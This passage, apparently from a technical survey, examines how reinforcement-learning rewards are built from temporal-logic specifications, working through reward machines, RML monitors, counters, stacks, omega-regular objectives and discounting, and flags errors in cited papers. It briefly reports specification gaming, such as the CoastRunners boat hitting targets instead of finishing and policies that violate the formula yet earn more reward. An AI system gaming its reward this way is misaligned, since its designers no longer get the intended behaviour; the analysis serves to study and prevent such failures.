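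A threshold of zero gives the same transitions in any units because it depends only on the sign of the robustness. Any other threshold is in the units of the signal, and the designer has to choose it and the weights by hand. The intervals need known bounds on the signals, as in the 2015 method. The agent observes the machine's state and perhaps some robustness values, but not the window of past measurements. It may therefore be unable to distinguish a driver who has been out of the right-hand lane for three steps from one who has been out for nine, although only one of them is about to be penalised.

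### A timer for each deadline

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) add the missing timing information to the machine's memory by translating the formula into an alternating timed automaton. The automaton is timed because it has a clock that transitions can check and reset. It is alternating because it can split into copies that must all succeed, which lets it track several deadlines at once. Where the automaton offers alternatives, the agent picks one as an extra action.

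In one example, a robot must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5, and from then on return within 1 second whenever it leaves. The agent chooses when to commit to the second requirement. After that, each departure starts a new timed check, which succeeds if the robot returns within 1 second and fails otherwise.

To encourage a safety margin, Bozkurt and colleagues treat each inequality as true with some probability. In the example, the probability is 0.5 at the region's boundary and reaches 1 half a unit inside it and 0 half a unit outside. The machine divides a total share of 1 among its possible conditions. When part of that share counts as outside, half of the part stays committed and the other half goes to a new timer. The reward is 0.1 times the share that is either committed or safely returned:

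| Position | Seconds since last row | Chance of being inside | Committed | Timer running | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | – | – | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the second row, for instance, 0.4 of the share counts as outside, so 0.2 stays committed and 0.2 starts a timer. By the last row, that timer has run for 1.2 seconds, and the 0.1 still on it is too late. The last three positions are all inside the region or on its boundary, so the robot hasn't missed a deadline, but it permanently loses a tenth of its future reward because it stayed so close to the boundary.

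Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, and when a task starts unfinished, the agent receives no reward until it completes the task. The theorem therefore can't apply to their own test task of visiting two regions in order. It also assumes particular discount factors, but they used 0.99 instead in the experiments.

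They tested the method in five simulated environments: CartPole and four with robotic arms or hands. The task was to move a position x above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required a return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either target. (The printed inequalities for this central region have a sign error that would make the task impossible, so the code must differ.) All agents used PPO for 400,000 steps, with five runs per method and 100 test episodes every 5,000 steps. The comparison agents received the online robustness as their reward at each step. Some observed the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and others had a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

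On the easier task, the new method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% and beat the comparison agents everywhere except in Fetch, one of the robot-arm environments, where those agents were competitive. On the harder task, the new method still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all episodes, while the comparison agents did much worse. A version with ordinary true-or-false inequalities had similar satisfaction rates but usually smaller margins, so the probabilities mainly affected how safely the agents satisfied the formula.

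The new method changes both the reward and the memory, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An agent with the same timers but a robustness reward would have been a useful comparison. Bozkurt and colleagues also smoothed the learning curves with a filter that keeps the highest recent value, which can hide temporary collapses in performance.

The method doesn't need bounds on the signals, because it never estimates future values. But someone has to choose how far from a boundary an inequality becomes certain. In the experiments, this distance was one unit of x, which the researchers rescaled separately for each environment. Every formula used only x, so they never had to weigh signals with different units, such as metres and metres per second, against each other. The memory holds at most 50 entries, and the machine treats any further timer as a failure, so an agent could lose reward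 on a formula with many overlapping deadlines even if it meets them all.

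## What can be specified when the monitor can count and store data?

Ordinary reward machines and LTLf formulas can't count without limit, so they can't require the delivery robot to make as many deliveries as it receives orders. If a now stands for an order and b for a delivery, and all the orders come first, the correct traces are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on.

No finite-state machine accepts exactly these traces. If a machine with k states did, it would be in one of only k states after each of k + 1 consecutive orders, so two different numbers of orders, i and j, would lead to the same state. The same deliveries would then produce the same result in both cases. Since the machine accepts i orders followed by i deliveries, it would also accept j orders followed by i deliveries, which it should reject.

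If episodes have a step limit, the number of orders is also limited, so a finite machine is enough. But it needs about 200 states to handle up to 100 orders, and someone has to write or generate those states. A monitor with a counter needs only a few lines, whatever the limit.

### A formula with a counter

In the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), an event is a set of named values, such as {action: "move", direction: "north", distance: 3}. An event type is a pattern for events. For example, move(x, y) matches any event whose action is "move" and binds the variables x and y, storing the event's direction in x and its distance in y. Event types serve as a labelling function, but they can pass on data as well as true-or-false facts.

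A term combines event types into a pattern for a whole trace. One of Donnelly and colleagues' terms binds x and y to the agent's first move. If x is "north", the next move must be south by the same distance y, and otherwise it must be north by y. No one has to list the possible distances. (Read literally, "otherwise" also covers a first move to the east, which the agent would have to follow with a move north.)

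After each event, the monitor rewrites the term into the pattern that the rest of the trace has to match, much as formula progression does for LTLf. Terms can also carry numbers. The formula for equal numbers of a and b is:

- Main = A⟨1⟩
- A⟨n⟩ = a (A⟨n+1⟩ ∨ B⟨n−1⟩)
- B⟨n⟩ = if n > 0 then b B⟨n−1⟩, else b

A⟨n⟩ requires an a, followed by either another a or the first b. B⟨n⟩ requires n + 1 events of type b. On the trace aabb, the monitor does the following:

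| Event | Term after the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A⟨1⟩ | |
| a | A⟨2⟩ ∨ B⟨0⟩ | currently false |
| a | A⟨3⟩ ∨ B⟨1⟩ | currently false |
| b | B⟨0⟩ | currently false |
| b | nothing remains | currently true |

The second a rules out B⟨0⟩, which requires a b, and turns A⟨2⟩ into A⟨3⟩ ∨ B⟨1⟩. The first b then rules out A⟨3⟩ and turns B⟨1⟩ into B⟨0⟩, so exactly one more b must follow.

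### Showing the agent the current term

In an RML reward machine, the agent's state consists of the environment's state and the current term, which gives a product process with terms in place of automaton states. The reward can depend on the verdict and on the term, so a designer can also reward the agent whenever the term changes.

In their main experiment, Donnelly and colleagues gave 100 for "currently true", 0 for "currently false" and −40 for "false". They added 10 for every change of term and 2 the first time the agent encountered a new pair of environment state and term. They describe the reward for changes of term as an automated form of reward shaping, but a fixed bonus isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. In the counting formula, every further a changes the term, so an agent that could produce one a per step forever would earn 10 each time without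 ever starting on the b's. Ignoring the exploration bonus, that is worth 100 with γ = 0.9, slightly less than the 109 for the trace ab. With γ = 0.95, it is worth 200, compared with 114.5 for ab. The experiments avoided this problem because they used γ = 0.9 and a task in which the agent observes A only once.

RMLGym, an earlier framework from 2023, also based rewards on the verdicts of an RML monitor, but it didn't show the monitor's state to the agent, so the rewards looked random. For example, moving onto a square marked C could be the correct next step or a failure, depending on events that the agent's state didn't record.

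### Tests on a grid of letters

Donnelly and colleagues tested their method in LetterEnv, a small grid with letters on some of its squares. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduced LetterEnv to test finite-state machines with added counters. In Donnelly and colleagues' version, the agent receives a number N between 1 and 10 when it reaches A. It then has to visit B, C and D in that order, with N visits to D, and it fails if it visits a letter out of order.

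One experiment compared the RML reward machine with a counting reward automaton, using tabular Q-learning and 20 runs for each N. Up to N = 3, the RML agent learned faster than an agent that used the automaton with ordinary Q-learning, but more slowly than an automaton agent that also learned from counterfactual machine states. Above N = 3, only the RML agent learned the task.

This doesn't show that agents with counters can't learn the task for larger N. The researchers gave the automaton a separate transition for each number it could receive and stopped at 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. Seven more transitions would have covered the whole range. The experiment shows that a variable in an event type saves the designer from writing these transitions. The comparison of learning speeds also has a weakness, because the two kinds of machine gave different rewards, and the paper mentions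 an exploration bonus for the RML agent and the counterfactual learner but not for the agent with ordinary Q-learning.

A second experiment tested whether showing the agent the monitor's state helps. With N fixed at 1, agents that observed the current term learned the task within 1,000 episodes, with or without the reward for changes of term. Agents trained with RMLGym didn't learn it reliably. But the agents also explored at different rates. The RMLGym agent started with 75% random actions and multiplied that share by 0.999 at each update, while the others started at 40% and multiplied by 0.99. If the updates happened once per episode, 28% of the RMLGym agent's actions were still random at the end, compared with almost none for the others. The researchers chose the RMLGym settings by searching for the best performance, but this many random moves would still cause frequent failures in a task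 where one wrong letter is enough to fail.

Donnelly and colleagues also compared the size of specifications on a task where the agent observes A N times and then B. The next letter must be C if N is less than a constant M, and D otherwise. They report that the number of branches a designer has to write stays constant for RML but grows in proportion to M for reward machines and counting automata. They argue that counting automata can't compare N with M because a transition can only test whether a counter is zero.

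But a counting automaton can count down from M instead, and then testing for zero is enough. Bester and colleagues' definition allows a transition to add any constant to a counter, so these five transitions work for every M:

| State | Event | Counter before | Next state | Change to counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | 0 | counting | add M − 1 |
| counting | A | above 0 | counting | subtract 1 |
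| counting | A | 0 | counting | none |
| counting | B | above 0 | C must follow | none |
| counting | B | 0 | D must follow | none |

With M = 3, for example, the counter is 2 after one A, 1 after two, and 0 after three or more. In this task, RML therefore has an advantage only over reward machines without counters.

### Two swapped branches

The RML formula printed for this task contains a mistake. It sets M to 3 and counts the A's in n, so that n equals N when B arrives. Its last line is, in simplified form:

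C⟨n⟩ = if n > 2.5 then c, else d

After one A, n is 1 and the formula requires D, but the task requires C because 1 is less than 3. After three A's, the formula requires C, but the task requires D. The branches are swapped, so the formula is wrong for every N. Changing "n > 2.5" to "n < 2.5" would correct it.

An agent that learned to satisfy the printed formula perfectly would fail the stated task in every episode, and an independent monitor compiled from the same formula would report success each time. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison of sizes. The researchers trained no agents on this task, so no training result could have revealed the mistake.

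### Counters and stacks

Researchers have extended reward machines and LTLf in several other ways, and only some of them allow unlimited counting.

| Formalism | What it adds | Same number of a's and b's, for every number? | What keeps it manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reward automaton | counters | yes | a limit on episode length |
| Pushdown reward machine | a stack of symbols | yes | showing the agent only the top of the stack |
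| First-order reward machine | "all" and "any" in transitions | no | a finite set of objects |
| LTLf modulo theories, restricted version | conditions on data | no | no comparisons between values at different steps |

With two or more counters, a counting automaton can simulate any computer program. Bester and colleagues limit the length of episodes, which also limits the values of the counters. The agent's state space is then finite, and they prove that their counterfactual version of tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

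In one task, an agent in an office collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states however many letters there are, while an equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum number of letters. The agent also learned faster with the counting automaton than with the reward machine. When the task was to deliver exactly one letter, the two methods performed similarly.

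A stack stores a sequence of symbols, and the machine can read and remove only the most recent one. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack for a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and then return along the same path. The machine adds each step of the outward path to the stack, and on the way back the top symbol determines the move the agent has to make next.

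Counters can also encode the path, but only as a very large number. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of 20 moves in four directions. An agent that sees the whole stack also has to distinguish this many sequences. If it sees only the top symbol, it has to distinguish only four directions and can still follow the best policy.

The experiments fit this analysis. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. The agent that saw the whole stack and the one that used counters with ordinary Q-learning succeeded only in the smallest maze, and the counterfactual learner with counters didn't succeed in any. But episodes also had a limit on computing time, and Varricchione and colleagues think the slow counter updates probably ended many of them early.

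In a delivery task, agents trained on sequences of four deliveries could make eight in tests, provided they used a hierarchical method with separate policies for subtasks. In another environment, agents had to remember whether each of eight balls had an odd or even number. On the larger of two maps, only the agent with the pushdown machine learned the task, while an agent with a recurrent network failed.

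Hiding most of the stack can hurt the agent's performance. In a task where the agent had to request one unit of soap for each of up to five paint stains, only the agent that saw all five stack symbols performed optimally. A single stack also can't express every counting task. Bester and colleagues' office task needs two counters because the number of letters has to match both the number of coffees and the number of deliveries.

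### Quantifiers and data

Remembering which places the agent has visited can make a reward machine large, just as counting can. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac et al., 2025) studies tasks such as "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one". An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each possible set of visited yellow checkpoints, which means up to 64 states for six checkpoints. A first-order reward machine needs only one transition with the condition "all yellow". It keeps a list of what the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state, and makes the transition once every yellow checkpoint is on the list.

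The agent still has to distinguish all 64 combinations, because its state must include one bit for each checkpoint. But the machine itself is smaller and easier to learn. Ardon and colleagues' program infers it from traces, so no one has to write it. On their most complex task, the program found the correct first-order machine, while a program that looked for an ordinary reward machine timed out. On a simpler task where both kinds of machine had the same number of states, performance was similar. Agents also learned faster with four or six yellow checkpoints when they could reuse the machine and policies from a version of the task with two.

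Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues, in *Do It for HER*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, add data to LTLf instead. They replace atoms with conditions such as

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

which is true when a warehouse robot is within distance r of an object that has the ID H123 and weighs less than 10. A general-purpose program called an SMT solver evaluates the condition at each step, so nobody has to write a labelling function for it.

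The full logic, LTLf modulo theories, can also compare a variable with its value at the next step. This makes it undecidable in general whether any trace satisfies a given formula. For many kinds of data, a known procedure finds a satisfying trace if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. Olivieri and colleagues remove comparisons between steps, so each condition behaves like an ordinary atom and the formula compiles to a finite automaton. This restricted version can express "weighs less than 10" but not "go back the same distance", and it can't count without limit.

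They tested it on a simulated car that had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park. Rewards were sparse, so they combined counterfactual machine states with hindsight experience replay, which treats the state an agent ended up in as if it had been the goal. In 20 runs of each method, only the combination learned this task. On three robot-arm tasks, no method was clearly best at reaching the goal, but the combination learned faster on two of them.

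The extended version of *Do It for HER* (2026) gives the condition for correct parking as

|x − a| + 0.2|y − b| + 0.02|α − c| + 0.02|β − d| < 0.0144

where x and y are the car's position, α and β are the sine and cosine of its angle, and a, b, c and d are the target values. If the position is exactly right, the condition still holds when the car is about 33 degrees off the intended angle. Speed doesn't appear in it, so a car that drives straight through the space also counts as parked. A labelling function could contain the same flaws, but here anyone who reads the formula can find them.

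### What unlimited memory costs

An RML monitor that counts can have infinitely many terms, which makes the agent's state space infinite. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that standard tabular algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to converge, and their experiments use only tasks with finitely many terms. They suggest giving stored numbers to a neural network as inputs, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Optimal values can still exist with unlimited memory. Varricchione and colleagues note that their rewards stay bounded however tall the stack grows, so repeated updates of all the values would converge in theory, although no computer could store the infinite table.

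Unlimited memory can also make it harder to reach a final verdict. To report "false" rather than "currently false", a monitor has to establish that no continuation can satisfy the specification. No algorithm can decide this for every machine with two counters, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Whether a satisfying continuation exists is decidable for deterministic machines with one stack. Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about RML specifications are decidable.

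A step limit can make the verdicts computable again if there are finitely many possible events and the machine changes only when an event occurs. A program could then try every continuation, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of steps left. With four possible events and 20 steps left, there are about a trillion full-length continuations.

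## When does maximising the synthesised reward fail to satisfy the formula?

When episodes end, the reward can be 1 at the last step if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is then the probability that the trace satisfies the formula, so the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to satisfy it.

This reward is very sparse, so most designers instead reward the agent at every step, discount later rewards, or add up the rewards for several formulas. With any of these changes, the optimal policy can be one that violates the formula, and a better learning algorithm will then find that policy faster.

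### A reward for staying on the island

In Island Navigation, an agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the surrounding water. Adalat and Belardinelli give their monitors a weight of 100 for G ¬*in_water*, 50 for F *at_goal* and −1 for each step. The discount factor is 0.9 and an episode has at most 100 steps. Under their definition of the product process, the monitor gives a reward at every step, so the agent receives 99 for each step on dry land and 149 for the step onto the goal.

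If the goal ends the episode, the agent gets the 149 only once. Staying dry earns 99 + 0.9 × 99 + 0.81 × 99 and so on, which adds up to about 990. The best policy is therefore to stay away from the goal, even when the agent is next to it.

Adalat and Belardinelli do not make this calculation. Its result depends on when the monitor pays and when the episode ends, as these returns from the starting square show:

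| Payment and end of episode | Straight to the goal | Staying dry for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| pays at every step, goal ends the episode | 377 | 990 |
| pays at every step, episode continues after the goal | 1,354 | 990 |
| pays only at the last step, goal ends the episode | 109 | 0.003 |

The paper mentions only that water ends the episode. But Leike and colleagues, who designed the environment, state as a general rule that entering a goal cell ends the episode, and their code for Island Navigation ends it both at the goal and in the water. MASA's *Island Navigation*, a separate port that places the goal four steps from the start, does the same. The first row of the table therefore applies unless Adalat and Belardinelli changed the rule.

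The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Average task completion was between 76% and 77% with both monitors, compared with about 97% with the handwritten reward. The completion score depends on the agent's final distance from the goal, scaled by a maximum of 12, and is 0 if the agent enters the water. The island has 20 dry squares besides the goal, at an average distance of 3 steps from it. An agent that ended each episode on one of these squares at random would score 75% on average.

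However, an agent that reached the goal in 76% of episodes and ended in the water in the rest would score 76%. The averages also include early episodes, when the agent was still exploring. The paper doesn't report how many episodes ended at the goal, in the water and at the step limit, which would settle the question.

For Frozen Lake, the printed weights are 10 for F *reach_goal*, −10 for G ¬*reach_hole* and −1 per step. Taken literally, they give the agent a reward of −11 for every step on which it is safe and still under way, but −1 for the step onto the goal. Falling into a hole would also give −1, unless the designer had set a special penalty for violations. Without such a penalty, the best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible, by falling into a hole if one is nearer than the goal. Yet agents trained with the Boolean monitor had a higher completion score than those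 trained with the handwritten reward, so the program may not compute rewards exactly as the paper describes.

A designer could fix the island reward by raising the weight for the goal. Next to the goal, the agent compares 99 plus this weight with 990, so the weight, currently 50, has to exceed 891. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to exceed 9,801. The behaviour that the reward favours therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the weights.

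### Paying for changes instead of levels

The island reward goes wrong because the monitor pays for the same fact again and again. An alternative is to pay only when the monitor's value changes. Let Vₙ be the weighted value of the formulas after n steps, which is 100 while the agent is dry, 150 once it has also reached the goal, and 0 if it enters the water without having reached the goal. The reward for step n is Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁, and over an episode of N steps the total is

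(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_N − V_N₋₁) = V_N − V₀

Every value in between cancels out. Reaching the goal is now worth 50, staying dry is worth 0 and entering the water is worth −100, however long each takes. The designer still has to apply the −1 per step separately, because Adalat and Belardinelli write it as a weight on a formula that is always true, and the value of such a formula never changes.

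With the step cost and a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal returns 33.0, staying dry returns −10.0 and the quickest way into the water returns −83.7, so the best policy is now the intended one.

When each reward is the change in the monitor's value, discounting stops the rewards from cancelling exactly, so behaviour that violates the formula can get a higher return than behaviour that satisfies it. Suppose a cart has to be at its goal when the episode ends, the monitor's value is 1 while the cart is there and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. A cart that enters the goal on step 1 and leaves for good on step 11 violates the formula, but its return is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 because the −1 for leaving is discounted more than the 1 for entering. A cart that satisfies the formula by arriving on step 20 and staying gets only 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14.

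Multiplying the new value by the discount factor removes this error. If the reward for step n is γVₙ − Vₙ₋₁, the discounted return is

(γV₁ − V₀) + γ(γV₂ − V₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γV_N − V_N₋₁) = γᴺV_N − V₀

In an episode of 30 steps, the cart that left its goal now gets 0 and the cart that stayed gets 0.9³⁰ = 0.04.

This is the same expression as in potential-based reward shaping, with the monitor's value as the potential Φ. But shaping adds the expression to a reward that already expresses the task, and the addition is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if Φ is 0 when the episode ends.

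When the same expression is the agent's entire reward, only the term γᴺV_N depends on the agent's behaviour, so setting V_N to 0 would give every policy the same return. A designer who wants the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell therefore needs both a reward for the final verdict and a separate shaping term in which V_N is 0. The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, not how quickly the agent finds one.

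When the monitor rewards only changes, an agent no longer receives a steady reward for satisfying a safety formula. With the discounted version, an agent that stays dry for 100 steps without reaching the goal gets a return of −99.997 and one that drowns gets −100, because discounting removes almost all the difference between them.

Rewarding changes is also wrong for some tasks. In Pendulum, for example, a designer may want the pendulum to spend as much time upright as possible. Each additional upright step then has value, and rewarding the level at each step expresses that directly.

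### When discounting favours the less reliable policy

Discounting can reverse the ranking of two policies even if the monitor pays only once, on success. Suppose the delivery robot can take a slow route, on which it succeeds with probability 0.9 after 50 unrewarded steps, or a fast route, on which it succeeds with probability 0.7 after 5. With γ = 0.95, the expected returns are

- slow route: 0.9 × 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.069
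- fast route: 0.7 × 0.95⁵ = 0.542

The fast route returns nearly eight times as much, although it violates the formula three times as often.

A discount factor above about 0.9944 would correct the ranking. In any finite environment where the agent receives a single reward for success, some discount factor below 1 is high enough, because each policy's return approaches its probability of success as γ approaches 1, and there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies to compare. But this threshold depends on the environment. If the slow route took 500 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.9994. Someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate it in advance.

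When the task repeats, even a discount factor very close to 1 may not help. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. An electrical wire dangles across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can go from A to B the long way round, through D and C, and then retrace its steps. Or it can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens the short path permanently. A reward machine gives the robot a reward for each completed round.

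To put numbers on this, suppose each side of the square takes five moves, the repair takes no time and a round pays 1. A safe round takes 30 moves and a round on the repaired path takes 20:

| Discount factor | Safe patrol | Attempting the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.84 | 3.59 |
| 0.999 | 32.8 | 39.6 |

With these distances, trying to repair the wire has a higher return than avoiding it at every discount factor between 0 and 1, even though it lowers the probability that the robot patrols forever from 1 to 0.8. If the repair works, the robot completes 50% more rounds in the same time, and this gain outweighs the risk of failure. Hahn and colleagues point out that maximising the expected total reward is different from maximising the probability that the reward is positive.

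### Rewards for formulas about infinite traces

A patrol has no natural end, so its formula, G F *round*, is defined over infinite traces and requires the robot to complete a round infinitely often. This is an omega-regular property, meaning a property of infinite traces that a finite automaton can describe. Every property that LTL can express is omega-regular.

An infinite trace has no last state, so whether an automaton accepts it depends on which states or transitions occur infinitely often. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its accepting transitions occurs infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of states to avoid and a set to repeat. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, every state to avoid occurs only finitely often and at least one state to repeat occurs infinitely often.

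In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues translated deterministic Rabin automata into rewards. According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh's group hoped that maximising the discounted reward would also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) reports that this translation fails, and the patrol example is adapted from the original counterexample. Automata with several pairs add a further difficulty, because the same state may need to be avoided under one pair and repeated under another, so no fixed reward for visiting it is right.

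Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used Büchi automata instead and presented what they describe as the first solution for agents that learn without a model of the environment. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, a lottery decides whether the run ends:

1. With probability 1 − ζ, the run ends and the agent receives a reward of 1.
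2. With probability ζ, the run continues and the agent receives nothing.

The agent maximises its total reward without discounting. It wins the lottery with probability 1 − ζᵏ on a trace with k accepting transitions, and with probability 1 if there are infinitely many. On the patrol, the safe policy therefore has an expected reward of 1. The policy that attempts the repair has an expected reward of 0.8, because a robot that breaks down before its first round never enters the lottery. How quickly the robot completes its rounds no longer affects the expected reward.

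A low ζ can still be misleading. Compare a robot that always completes three rounds and then breaks down with one that patrols forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks down immediately:

| Policy | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.9 | ζ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| three rounds, then a breakdown | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.030 |
| patrols forever half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With ζ = 0.5, the robot that never satisfies the formula has the higher reward. The theorem, as Hahn and colleagues restate it in 2023, applies to finite product processes. It guarantees that when ζ is above a threshold that depends on the environment, every memoryless policy whose values are close enough to the optimum also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

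A high ζ makes the reward sparse again. With ζ = 0.99, the robot has to complete 100 rounds on average before it wins, which takes 3,000 moves on the safe patrol.

### Automata that guess

Büchi automata create a separate problem because deterministic ones can't express some formulas, such as F G p ("from some point on, p always holds"). A nondeterministic automaton can, by guessing when that point has come. It stays in one state until the guess, then moves to another where every step with p is accepting, and the run fails if p is ever false after that. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the guess as an extra action.

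This is harmless for F G p, since the agent can wait until it can keep p true. But suppose an automaton has to guess the result of a coin toss before the toss, and fails if it guesses wrong. Every trace has a correct guess, so the automaton accepts all traces. An agent that has to guess in advance would still fail half the time.

*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* calls an automaton "good for MDPs" if it avoids this problem, so that the best policy on the product process satisfies the original formula with the highest possible probability. The usual choice is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes its states as divided into a deterministic set and a nondeterministic set. The automaton makes its guesses before it enters the deterministic set, which contains all the accepting transitions. The coin-toss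 automaton can have this form too, so the construction must also ensure that guessing does not lower the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula.

A deterministic Rabin automaton can also be translated into a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs, and *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* describes this translation as fairly easy. Streett automata, whose acceptance condition is the negation of a Rabin condition, are harder to translate. They suit lists of requirements such as "if customers order infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often", but translating them into ordinary Büchi automata can make them exponentially larger. The paper avoids this by using an alternating automaton, which can track several requirements at once and grows only linearly with the size of the original.

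### Average rewards

Another way to avoid discounting is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, but this doesn't fix a bad rule for giving rewards. If the patrol robot receives a reward of 1 per round, the safe policy averages 1/30 ≈ 0.033 per step and attempting the repair averages 0.8/20 = 0.04, so maximising the average still selects the wrong policy.

Le, Wagner and colleagues proved in 2024 that every omega-regular objective in a finite environment can be translated correctly into average rewards. The translation requires a reward machine with finite memory. They also showed that an agent can find an optimal policy in the limit by approximately solving a series of discounted problems.

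In 2025, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues presented a method for agents that learn in one run, without resets. They assume that the formula is an absolute liveness property, which no finite beginning of a trace can violate, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes the office robot, because it can break down permanently.

### Combining a formula with other rewards

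A formula on infinite traces can require endless patrols but can't express a preference for short ones. Hahn and colleagues' omega-regular reward machine can do both, because it is a reward machine in which the designer also marks some transitions as accepting. The agent should first maximise the probability that accepting transitions occur infinitely often, then maximise the discounted reward among the policies that achieve this. Marking the end of each office round as accepting makes the safe patrol the best policy.

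To turn these priorities into a single reward, Hahn and colleagues divide each run into two phases. In the first phase, the agent collects the machine's ordinary rewards. With discount factor λ, this phase ends with probability 1 − λ at each step, so a reward n steps away is weighted by λⁿ on average, as in discounting. (The printed definition swaps λ and 1 − λ, but the figure's caption is correct.) In the second phase, the agent plays the lottery with ζ for a prize of f instead of 1.

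The prize has to be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by neglecting the formula. Hahn and colleagues' proof uses a bound of roughly

largest difference in discounted reward ÷ smallest loss in probability

where the loss compares the best policy with those that don't maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. If the largest difference in reward is 100 and the best of these inferior policies succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 1, the bound is about 500. If it succeeds with probability 0.999, the bound is about 100,000. Once f is large enough, ζ also has to be close enough to 1. The proof shows that suitable values exist for every finite product process, but calculating them requires the transition probabilities.

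A best policy may not exist. In Hahn and colleagues' example, an agent writes an endless sequence of letters and earns 1 for each *a* and 0 for each *b*, but it has to write *b* infinitely often. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, writing *a* 500 times and *b* from then on returns 99.3, and switching after 1,000 steps returns 99.996. Switching later always brings the return closer to 100, but the agent could reach 100 only by never writing *b*, which would violate the requirement. The theorems therefore guarantee only near-optimal policies.

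This affects one of the paper's proposed uses, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent gets rewards for hitting targets although its designers expected it to finish the race. Hahn and colleagues suggest rewarding the boat for targets only if it eventually finishes, but they didn't test this. If the boat can hit targets indefinitely and finish at any time, the combined objective favours postponing the finish for as long as possible, as with the agent that keeps writing *a*. Requiring the boat to finish by a deadline would prevent that.

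Hahn and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning on nine small problems, whose product processes had between 6 and 1,254 states. The values of the learned policies matched the exact solutions, which they could calculate because they knew the probabilities. In the patrol problem, the agent learned to avoid the wire with ζ = 0.5, which is sufficient because the safe patrol succeeds with probability 1. The learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.999, although the theory is for undiscounted totals, so the comparison with exact solutions was a necessary check.

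### How much can an agent learn from finite experience?

Even a faithful reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a good policy after a known number of steps. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a river every day, forever, and must never fall in. One bridge is safe, and the other drops the robot into the water with probability p at each crossing. A robot that always uses the faulty bridge eventually falls in with probability 1, however small p is.

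If p is one in a million, 10,000 test crossings of the faulty bridge have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. More crossings would raise that chance, but with a small enough p the fault would still probably go undetected, so no fixed number of crossings is enough for every pair of bridges. The robot may finish testing with no evidence about which bridge is safe, and choosing the wrong one lowers its probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0.

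Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in 2021 that no learning algorithm can guarantee a policy that is probably close to optimal for safety formulas on infinite traces, if the number of samples may depend on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They also showed that some kinds of translation from LTL to rewards are impossible without knowing those probabilities.

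Yang, Littman and Carbin showed that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee exactly when its truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, as with X b. Neither F b nor G ¬w qualifies on infinite traces, because a delivery or an accident can come arbitrarily late.

If a step limit allows the robot only 100 crossings, the faulty bridge with p equal to one in a million causes an accident in about one episode out of 10,000. Choosing the wrong bridge then barely reduces the probability of success, and a p large enough to matter would show up in a manageable number of tests.

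Knowledge about the environment can also help. If an engineer knows that the probability of an accident on each crossing is either 0 or at least 1%, then 500 crossings without an accident are strong evidence that a bridge is safe, since a faulty bridge would have less than a 1% chance of completing that many without an accident. The proofs for the lottery reward need similar knowledge, because how close ζ has to be to 1 depends on the environment's probabilities.

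## When does satisfying the formula fail to achieve what was intended?

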